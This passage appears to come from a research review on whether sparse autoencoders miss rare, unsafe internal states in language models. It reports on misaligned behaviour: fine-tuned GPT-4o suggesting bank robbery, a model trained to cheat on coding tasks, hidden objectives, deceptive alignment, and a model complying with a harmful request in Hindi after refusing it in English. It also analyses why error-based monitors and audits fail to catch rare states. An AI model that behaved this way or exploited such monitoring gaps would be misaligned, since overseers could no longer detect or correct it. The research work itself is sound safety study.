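$$e^{-10/100} \approx 0.90$$

The latent would therefore count as dead about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. The state would occur about 400 times in a run of that length, and after roughly 360 of those occurrences the latent would be declared dead before the state occurred again.

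If the researcher only reports the number of dead latents, mistaking a rarely firing latent for a dead one makes the SAE look slightly worse than it is. If the researcher deletes dead latents after training, the state loses its latent. The auxiliary loss could do the same damage during training. It could fit the latent to unrelated errors for most of the run, and the state occurs at only 400 positions that could correct this. The 2-million-token window for ghost gradients is even shorter, so the latent would count as dead 98% of the time.

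With Bricken and colleagues' longer window of 102 million activations, the latent has a 64% chance of firing before each check, but only a 17% chance of passing all four. But their last check came a tenth of the way through training, so a latent that learned to represent the state after that could no longer be reset.

The earlier sample-size formula gives a window of about 300 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing the state at least once, and about 1.6 billion for the same chance of seeing ten examples to label. Keeping the latents that haven't fired and recording when one fires in use takes less compute, and a monitor could do the same for activations in empty grid cells. Latents like those in the ultralow density cluster would cause false alarms, but the alignment score could help screen them out.

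## What the reconstruction error contains

When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, some or all of that feature's contribution stays in the reconstruction error. The error may also contain noise, or common structure that a sparse dictionary can't represent. An analyst could search the error for lost states if it consisted mostly of rare features, but the evidence so far suggests a mixture, and the usual measurements show very little about any single rare state.

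### Averages that barely register a lost state

Researchers usually measure the error in two ways. *Explained variance* compares the squared error with how much the activations vary around their mean, **x̄**:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

The *splice test* replaces each activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measures how much the prediction loss rises. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls the rise in loss the *splice cost*.

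Many papers turn this cost into a percentage called *loss recovered*. O'Neill and colleagues define it as

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L}{L_{0} - L}$$

where *L* is the normal loss, *L*<sub>SAE</sub> the loss with the reconstruction in place, and *L*<sub>0</sub> the loss with zeros in place of the activation. Zeros usually ruin the model's predictions, so high scores are easy to get. If the three losses are 2.5, 3 and 12.5, loss recovered is 95%, although the model now gives the correct token only about 61% of its former probability on (geometric) average. Some studies use the mean activation instead of zeros, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that the two versions aren't comparable.

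Suppose an SAE explains 80% of the variance, and replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions raises the average loss by 0.1 nats. The model enters a rare state at one position in 100,000, where the SAE returns only the mean activation and so loses all information about the state. If these activations are as far from the mean as others, explained variance falls from 80% to 79.9992%. Suppose also that using the reconstruction at these positions lowers the probability of the correct token from 99% to 0.1%. The loss there rises by 6.9 nats, but the average increase over all positions grows only from 0.1 to 0.10007 nats.

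An SAE can even score better on the splice test because it drops an unsafe state. In the refund network, the toy SAE gives the odd request the same reconstruction as an ordinary one. With that reconstruction in place, the network would correctly refuse the refund, and its prediction loss would fall.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers the *KL divergence*, which compares all of the model's output probabilities before and after the splice. The corrected refund would be a change in behaviour by this measure. But an average KL divergence is no more sensitive to rare states than an average loss. Gurnee also reports the 99.9th percentile, but 100 times as many positions lie above it as have the odd state.

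### When one direction holds most of the variance

Explained variance gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary most. In the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. This happens because of *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain positions.

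If this direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported figure by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. An analyst who saw only the first number would think the reconstruction was missing almost nothing.

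Delisle and Tan then removed the main direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Massive activations therefore make the error look smaller than it is, but they don't explain most of the error.

A component's share of the variance also doesn't determine its effect on behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the activation vectors for concepts into two parts, the smaller of which held about 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced the smaller part with the matching part for another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger part had this effect in 5%. An SAE could therefore explain over 90% of the variance and still lose the part that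 most affects the model's answers, though the experiment didn't test whether SAEs do.

### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error is made of. They used 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations from general text. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. For Llama, this should also remove most of the effect of massive activations, which occur mainly at the first position.

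For each SAE, they looked for the matrix **B** that best predicts the error from the original activation:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{n}$$

**Bx** is the *linear error*, and the remainder **n** is the *nonlinear error*. **B** was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on the rest. The linear error explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the total error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case.

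A weighted sum of the activation's values also predicted the squared length of the error, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation, and often more than 90%. The length is a single number, so predicting it well requires much less information than predicting the whole vector.

Missing features could explain why both predictions work. Suppose the SAE has no latent for a feature with direction **d**, and nothing else in the activation overlaps with **d**. The missing part is then the component of **x** along **d**, which a matrix can extract exactly. The squared length of the sum of the missing features is also predictable from **x** if they are perpendicular and feature *i* always has strength *s<sub>i</sub>* when active. It is then the sum of *s<sub>i</sub>*² over the active missing features, which equals the inner product of **x** with the vector Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* **d**<sub>*i*</sub>.

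Part of the error is *shrinkage*, meaning that the reconstructions are shorter than the original activations, by about 10% for the Gemma models. Shrinkage doesn't account for all of the linear error, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. The similarity would be 1 if the linear error were only shrinkage.

Wider SAEs had less linear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed about the same at every width when the number of active latents was similar. In other layers, it fell somewhat with width. Wider and narrower SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

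### Does the nonlinear error contain missing features?

Engels and colleagues found several signs that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. For example, the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict, which suggests that this error is less like a sum of separate features.

They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors of a Gemma 2 9B SAE, which were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error were also easier for a language model to interpret, by about 5 percentage points. These differences are fairly small. The second SAE still explained about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that error probably has some sparse structure too.

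An ordinary SAE chooses its latents in a single step, so Engels and colleagues tried a slower method that searches for a better combination of latents for each activation. This method reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Latents from SAEs on the preceding components predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so some of that error may reflect computation that a single layer's dictionary doesn't capture.

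To find out which part of the error affects the model's predictions, they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction during the splice test. Each reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, perhaps slightly more for the linear error. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions too, and an analyst can't ignore it as noise.

### Are rare features most of the error?

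Engels and colleagues explain these results by assuming that an SAE learns the *m* most common features and that the error has three sources:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathrm{Introduced}(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_{i>m} w_i\, \mathbf{y}_i$$

The sum contains the less common features, with directions **y**<sub>*i*</sub> and strengths *w<sub>i</sub>*. *Dense* covers anything that a few directions can't represent, such as noise or some kinds of nonlinear structure. *Introduced* covers the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned, such as activating a latent too weakly. The paper suggests that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of the SAE's own mistakes.

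To check this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were the model's activations and ran them through the SAE again. This let them remove latents and add known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added. However, the method didn't work when they built activations from random directions, so it depends on how the real latents are arranged.

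If this account is right, missing rare features would make up only part of the linear error, which is about half of the total, so it is too strong to say that they make up most of the error. The trend across widths also suggests that some linear error would remain even in a very wide SAE. But some of the error probably comes from rare features, because the linear error shrinks as SAEs get wider, and the counts in Claude 3 Sonnet show that wider SAEs have latents for rarer concepts. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues, whose error had less linear structure, also fit this explanation.

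Rare features can also be important collectively even if no single one is. Suppose a million features are missing, and each is active at one position in a million. On average, one missing feature is then active at each position. Together, the missing features could account for a noticeable share of the error, though each would contribute only about a millionth of that share.

The regression also can't show whether the error contains a particular rare state. A state that occurs at one position in 100,000 would appear only 1.5 times, on average, among the 150,000 activations used to fit **B**, so both the matrix and the score for its predictions depend almost entirely on more common structure.

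### More harmful than a random error

Gurnee tested whether an SAE's error behaves like random noise. For each activation in GPT-2 small, Gurnee chose a random point as far from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction was. Gurnee then ran the splice test on 2 million tokens, once with the reconstructions and once with the random points. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the model's output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

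Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so shrinkage wasn't the reason for the damage. On individual tokens, many reconstructions were about as harmful as random points, but others were far worse.

Gurnee found no correlation between a token's frequency and how much more damage its reconstruction did than a random point. This is evidence against rare tokens being the main source of the extra damage. It doesn't rule out rare internal states as a cause, because those can also occur on common tokens.

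One possible explanation Gurnee gave was that random errors are an unfair comparison. If a model uses only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length is in dimensions it doesn't use. Another was that some features are active too often for a sparse dictionary to represent with few latents. For example, Gurnee estimated that an SAE would need about 20 active latents to represent a token's position in GPT-2 small. A reader of the post suggested that the SAE's error might be concentrated in directions that later layers use, whereas a random error is spread so thinly across directions that the model filters it out.

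*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested the first explanation. It confirmed Gurnee's result, then replaced the random errors with more realistic ones. Each realistic error pointed along the difference between two other activations, a direction in which the model's activations do vary. Most of the gap disappeared with this comparison. In layer 6, the SAE's errors and the realistic ones had nearly the same effect, although the results differed considerably between layers.

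So the errors aren't unusually harmful compared with other changes in directions that the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim's result also makes it unlikely that the error is mostly noise spread evenly over all dimensions, since that kind of noise did less damage. But the realistic errors came from ordinary activations, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the structure in the SAE's error is common or rare.

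Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether a list of latents is enough to describe an activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, they built artificial activations by combining latents. Small changes to a real activation hardly affect the model's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stable region, even when the researchers matched some statistical and geometric properties of real latents. They suspect that other properties of the latents also matter, so the missing information may lie in how latents combine as well as in the reconstruction error.

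### Keeping the error in the analysis

Researchers who trace how latents affect each other often keep the error as a separate term, called an *error node*. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, error nodes often have a substantial influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

The researchers examined these nodes in Gemma 2 2B as it predicted singular or plural verbs. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the next verb must agree with "girls", not "assistants". They measured *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the altered model does as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than the model with every node set to its average value.

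Replacing the error nodes at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 important latents in layers 18 and 19, while keeping the error nodes at their averages, raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The earlier errors therefore seem to affect the answer largely by helping the model compute these later latents.

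The participants prefer the explanation that the errors contain intermediate steps of a computation that takes several layers, so no single layer's SAE has a latent for the result until the computation is complete. The errors could also contain features that the SAEs missed. A reader proposed a simpler explanation, that without the errors, later layers receive unusual activations and don't work properly. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

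Rarity doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, because subject-verb agreement is so common. The participants find it strange that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss features for such a basic task.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) report in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that the error also contains information relevant to refusal, and so to safety.

An error node preserves a rare state but doesn't identify it. An analyst who traced the odd refund request would find that the error node had a large effect on the decision, and would conclude that the dictionary had missed something important. But the node's effect would appear to be almost zero when averaged over all requests.

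### The error as an alarm

An unusually large error might reveal a rare state even if nobody knows what the state is. Resampling uses this idea during training, and a monitor could use it after the SAE is finished. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) combine the size of the error with the activity of the latents in an *energy score*:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

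Here *s* is the median squared error on the training data, *z<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly latent *i* fires, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is how often it fired in training. A rare latent raises the score more than a common one firing at the same strength. One that fires at one position in 100,000 adds 2.5 times as much as one that fires at one in 100. The score can therefore rise for a rare state whether a latent represents it or it remains in the error.

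Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model only on simple stories without typos, then gave it text with typos. The average score rose from 527.9 on the training text to 568.7 on text with typos in half the words. When 80% of the words had typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the training average caught 99.8% of the altered passages and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones.

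If a dangerous state occurs in one passage in 100,000, the monitor would still raise about 2,300 false alarms for each occurrence. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would reduce this to about 200, but the monitor would miss 11% of passages with typos.

Harmless text can also have a high score. Modern poetry averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, well above the text with typos in half its words. Shakespeare was unusual for this model. A monitor on a deployed model could also give high scores to a new language, an unfamiliar file format or a customer with an odd writing style.

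Ordinary text can also produce large errors, because some tokens are hard to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues found that the size of the error is mostly predictable from the activation and that SAEs of different widths have large errors on the same tokens. An analyst could therefore predict the size of each error and flag only those much larger than predicted. A very rare state would have little effect on the fitted prediction, so its extra error could still stand out.

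But a rare state may leave only a small error. Suppose that ordinary errors vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations. The squared length of the error then averages 5.76, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the odd refund state adds 0.25 to one dimension, the squared length rises by about 0.06, well within its normal variation.

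In the affected dimension, the same change is five standard deviations, so a monitor on that dimension could easily detect it. An analyst who didn't know where to look could check every dimension, but ordinary errors alone would put at least one dimension five or more standard deviations from its average in about one activation in 760. That is more than 100 false alarms for every odd request. The calculation also assumes that the state affects only one of the dimensions being checked. A state spread over many dimensions could be too weak to detect in any of them.

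## Tests on refusal, misalignment and other safety-related behaviour

Ideally, an alarm based on reconstruction error would go off for a dangerous state that nobody has seen before. In most research on unsafe behaviour, however, researchers start with a behaviour they can already produce and look for the latents behind it. They have found latents for several kinds of misbehaviour, so SAEs don't lose every unsafe state. But these features were probably common in the fitting data, so the successes are weak evidence about rare states.

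### Latents for a misaligned persona

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice on a subject such as health. One version, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

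To see what had changed inside the model, they used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, fitted to 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and measure how much each latent's average activation rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest rise.
3. *Steer* the original model with each of these, by adding a multiple of the latent's dictionary entry to every activation, and have another model grade the answers.
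4. Keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment while the answers stay coherent.

The most effective latent, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its average rise in activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satire.

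The examples that activate a latent most strongly show what it responds to but not how often it fires. This SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token, so an average latent fires on about one token in 33,000, or some 4 million times in the fitting data. Toxic and sarcastic characters are common in web text, so there is no reason to think these latents fire unusually rarely.

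The SAE didn't need examples of GPT-4o misbehaving. Wang and colleagues think the model learned these personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthened them. If so, an unsafe behaviour can be rare in use and still depend on a feature that is common in the fitting data. A dictionary would then be less likely to lack a relevant latent than one would expect from how rarely the model misbehaves.

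Misbehaviour can also show up as the weakening of a common latent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the latent whose activation fell most in the misaligned models. This latent activates on instructional, explanatory web text, which is similar in tone to ChatGPT's usual responses. Strengthening it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all those models.

The toxic persona latent was barely active in some models that gave mildly misaligned answers after training on datasets written by people. Wang and colleagues suspect that this misalignment had a different cause, because these models also tended to produce garbled text.

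### How much the researchers knew beforehand

Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it with little sampling, and had a model that could recognize it. They also compared two versions of a model that differed only by a short period of fine-tuning.

The researchers then repeated the first step without the 44 prompts, using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An analyst who read descriptions of the top 100 might have noticed them. But two of the original ten latents fell outside the top 1,000, and the steering test still requires someone to know what counts as misbehaviour.

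Ranking latents by how much their average activation rises also favours common states. Suppose a latent starts firing at strength 10 on one token in 100,000. Its average rises by 0.0001, the same as for a latent that fires 0.001 more strongly on a tenth of all tokens. An analyst can therefore overlook the right latent even when the dictionary contains it.

Two of the same researchers later raised a related problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, so the earlier method may miss the most important ones. They instead estimate each latent's effect on a particular answer. If **g** is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer, **x** the activation, **x̄** the average activation and **d**<sub>*i*</sub> the dictionary entry of latent *i*,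 the estimate is

$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

This approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation's value along the latent's direction were set to its average. The researchers average this estimate over the prompt and compare good and bad answers to the same prompt. In a model trained to give inaccurate health information, the 100 latents with the largest differences included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 the earlier method selected.

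The method needs only one model, but it needs examples of the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of good and bad answers for emergent misalignment, and 148 for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. If a model misbehaved in one answer out of 100,000, collecting 35 bad answers would require sampling about 3.5 million answers and identifying the bad ones.

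The best evidence that a dictionary can reveal problems early comes from a test in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same test.

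A partial replication on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, found similar latents, including ones for villains and cruelty. Removing ten of these latents from a single layer made misaligned answers considerably less common but didn't eliminate them. These SAEs had been trained on some relevant material, since about 0.5% of their training data, or 2.5 million activations, came from insecure code and bad medical advice.

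An initial comparison in the same work also found substantially fewer relevant latents in SAEs trained on pretraining text than in SAEs trained on chat data. This agrees with the earlier experiment on refusal in a small Qwen chat model. OpenAI's SAE did well with pretraining text alone, perhaps because it was 16 times as wide and had 272 times as much data.

### An objective hidden on purpose

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether auditors find it. Sam Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, using a language model with a hidden objective. Techniques based on SAEs initially seemed to be the best at this sort of task. But Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline, and took this as a sign that training data is easier than expected to understand without interpretability tools.

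That result also limits what the audit can show about rare states. If searching the training data helps uncover an objective, the data must contain recognizable traces of it. A state that appears once in 100 million tokens, on text that looks ordinary, would leave far fewer such traces.

### A catalogue of dangerous subjects

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) catalogued latents for safety, which they describe as a low-frequency domain. They fitted SAEs with 20,480 latents each to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and published explanations of 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

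The fitting data consisted of questions and answers about the same four subjects, rather than general text, and a quarter of the 200,000 queries used to explain the latents were risky. The catalogue therefore shows that an SAE can find such concepts when they are plentiful, but not how often the latents fire on ordinary data or whether an SAE fitted to ordinary data would have them.

To select latents, Weng and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of queries. In each pair, one query contained a sensitive concept and the other was a language model's rewrite without it. They kept a latent if more than 75% of the queries that activated it contained the concept, and if it activated on more than 20% of the queries with that concept. The second condition excludes very specific latents, such as one that activates only on a phrase found in 1% of the queries with the concept, even if it never activates on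 queries without the concept.

For one layer, they counted safety-related latents while varying how many latents could be active at once:

| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no latents that passed the filter. Weng and colleagues argue that safety concepts are infrequent and occupy a small part of the activation space, so they get fewer latents as the dictionary entries spread out. A simpler possible explanation is that the average latent fires too often to indicate anything specific. When 2,000 of 20,480 latents are active at a time, it fires on about a tenth of all tokens.

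The catalogued latents can miss even common concepts. The researchers asked the model for the main function of each of 20 adult websites and recorded the activations of three latents that track such sites. The model confidently identified OnlyFans as an adult site, yet the three latents hardly fired. The researchers suggest that the model relied on features they hadn't observed or that it associates the site only weakly with explicit content. Rarity is unlikely to explain the result, since OnlyFans is widely discussed online.

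The catalogue covers subjects that a model may read or write about. Weng and colleagues leave privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment for future work. In deceptive alignment, a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

In one case study by Weng and colleagues, a model refused a request about child trafficking in English but complied when the request was in Hindi. The activation of a latent for sexual exploitation fell from 0.62 in English to zero in Hindi. They infer that the model doesn't understand the concept in Hindi, but it might represent the concept in a way that this latent doesn't detect. A second method, such as a linear probe trained on labelled Hindi requests, could help to tell these possibilities apart.

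### Harmful intent and 113 other tasks

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes for recognizing a user's harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmless test prompts looked dangerous, for example because they asked only for synonyms of the words in a harmful request.

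Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent did worse. Classifiers with five or more latents nearly matched the probes on familiar prompts but transferred less well to the new ones. The weaker transfer surprised Smith and colleagues, who had expected a few meaningful latents to generalize better than a probe that could pick up accidental patterns in the data.

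The researchers then tried to improve the SAEs, which had been fitted to pretraining text formatted as user prompts but not to real conversations. Fitting them to conversations helped, but not enough to match the probes. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' fitting data, and varying how many times these prompts were repeated, made no significant difference.

That last result is evidence against rarity as the main cause of the gap. If the SAEs lacked a good latent because harmful requests were scarce, training on more copies of them should have helped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the extra training was short, the results were noisy, and the added set also contained harmless prompts.

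Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructed activations. These did only slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so most of the information about harmful intent had survived reconstruction, even though no single latent captured it well. The feature-drift study found a similar pattern for refusal, but Cui and colleagues found that the reconstruction error also contains refusal information.

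In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly whether adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones improves results. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best ordinary classifier and the best classifier from the combined set, then compared the two on new test data.

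With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help on average when the researchers reduced the training data, flipped some of the labels or made one answer rare. In the most unbalanced case, 5% of the examples had the rarer answer, so it was 5,000 times as common as the odd refund requests.

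Performance hardly changed with SAE width, from 16,000 to a million latents. If the concepts had been too rare for the narrower SAEs, the wider ones should have done noticeably better. This fits the DeepMind result, but most of these tasks concern fairly common concepts, for which a shortage of latents is unlikely.

A latent for "living room" failed in a different way. It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The trafficking latent in the Hindi example could also be too specific to the wording.

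The comparison also depends on how good the ordinary classifiers are. On 60 of the tasks, SAE-based classifiers that read only the last token beat ordinary ones 2.2% of the time. Letting the SAE-based classifiers use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifiers use the whole text too.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found more mixed results when it tested whether SAE latents in Gemma 2 models can distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This matters because a model that can't distinguish them may make up an answer. Within one kind of question, probes on the activations did better than the latents. On other kinds, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probes. A latent can therefore generalize well, but success on one dataset doesn't show that it will.

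### Why a lost comparison isn't a lost state

When a linear probe classifies new data accurately, the activations must contain information that separates the two classes. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that it has a single feature for the property. A probe for harmful intent could add up weak signals from dozens of features, such as those for violence, secrecy and the style of jailbreak prompts.

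An SAE can do badly on such a test for reasons unrelated to rarity. Suppose it divides harmful intent among ten common latents, including one for weapons and one for fraud. Each fires on a different tenth of harmful requests and never on harmless ones. The best single latent then has an AUC of only 0.55, though a classifier that uses all ten would be perfect.

A latent can also be too broad. If a latent for violence fires equally strongly on every harmful request and on half the harmless ones, its AUC is 0.75. In the refusal experiment on the Qwen chat model, the closest latent from web text was similarly broad and responded to harm in general. Rarity may have contributed there, but a low score can't show that it did.

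Marks argues that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. For Marks, the DeepMind experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that one this large suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. The researcher also granted that harmful intent might not be a real concept inside the model.

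Another reader of the post suggested that the SAE may have learned the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the one in the labels. A probe trained on the labels would then score better, even though the latent described the model more accurately. The reader proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as refusal. This seems a better test for safety, because an analyst usually wants to predict behaviour rather than reproduce human labels.

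### Unknown concepts and rare ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the poor results for SAEs come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, so other methods can use labelled examples or ask a language model. They consider SAEs more useful for finding out which concepts matter, because a dictionary provides a long but manageable list to choose from.

One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit". They found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. In another example, closer to safety, researchers applied SAEs to a dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers and found that people often preferred toxic ones.

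A latent used to suggest concepts doesn't have to be very reliable, because a researcher can then label the data for the suggested concept directly and check whether the pattern is real. This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate ideas, and it fits OpenAI's experience with the persona latents, where few people would have guessed that sarcasm was involved.

But an unknown concept can still be common. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand. Their example is surprise, a familiar idea that might turn out to predict which headlines people click on. A dictionary is likely to have a latent for a concept that common.

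A rare state that researchers don't already know about is harder to find. Even if a latent represents it, the state must appear in the data they analyse, and often enough for its latent to stand out from thousands of others. A state that occurs in one answer out of 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing at all in a dataset of 10,000 answers. If it appeared once, no statistical comparison would single it out.

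A probe can detect a rare behaviour that someone already knows about, and a dictionary may well reveal a common behaviour that nobody has thought of. The refund error is both rare and unknown, so the advantage Peng and colleagues describe largely disappears in the case where it would be most valuable.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems, and expects more from cases where researchers know what they want to change but lack data that isolates it. One such case is removing a classifier's reliance on gender without gender labels. This also requires the dictionary to have suitable latents, but researchers at least know which concept to look for.

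### The frequency that these studies leave fixed

None of these studies makes an unsafe behaviour progressively rarer in an SAE's fitting data and measures when the latent for that behaviour disappears. Google DeepMind's experiment with repeated prompts comes closest, but it varied harmful requests from users rather than misbehaviour by the model, and it started from SAEs that were already trained.

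Two other studies kept their dictionaries fixed and varied the frequency of examples in other training data. Wang and colleagues changed the share of bad examples in the model's fine-tuning data, and Kantamneni and colleagues changed the balance of examples used to train the classifiers. In a toy model, Weng and colleagues imitated rarity by giving errors on safety data a tenth of the usual weight, but they kept that weight constant and varied the number of active latents.

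So the claim that SAEs lose rare unsafe states still rests on how they handle rare states in general. That inference seems reasonable because an SAE's loss function doesn't depend on whether a state is safe.

The published cases are a biased sample. Suppose a model has 50 unsafe states and its dictionary has useful latents for five of them. Researchers who start from the dictionary will find at most those five, so their papers will report only successes. Those who start from a behaviour will mostly choose behaviours that are easy to produce. Even the negative results concern concepts that someone could name and label, such as harmful intent.

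Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that current methods are sufficient for serious failures that behavioural tests also handle poorly. The persona latents are an encouraging exception, since the activation of one of them rose before the standard test showed any misalignment. But researchers had already identified that latent by studying models that misbehaved openly.
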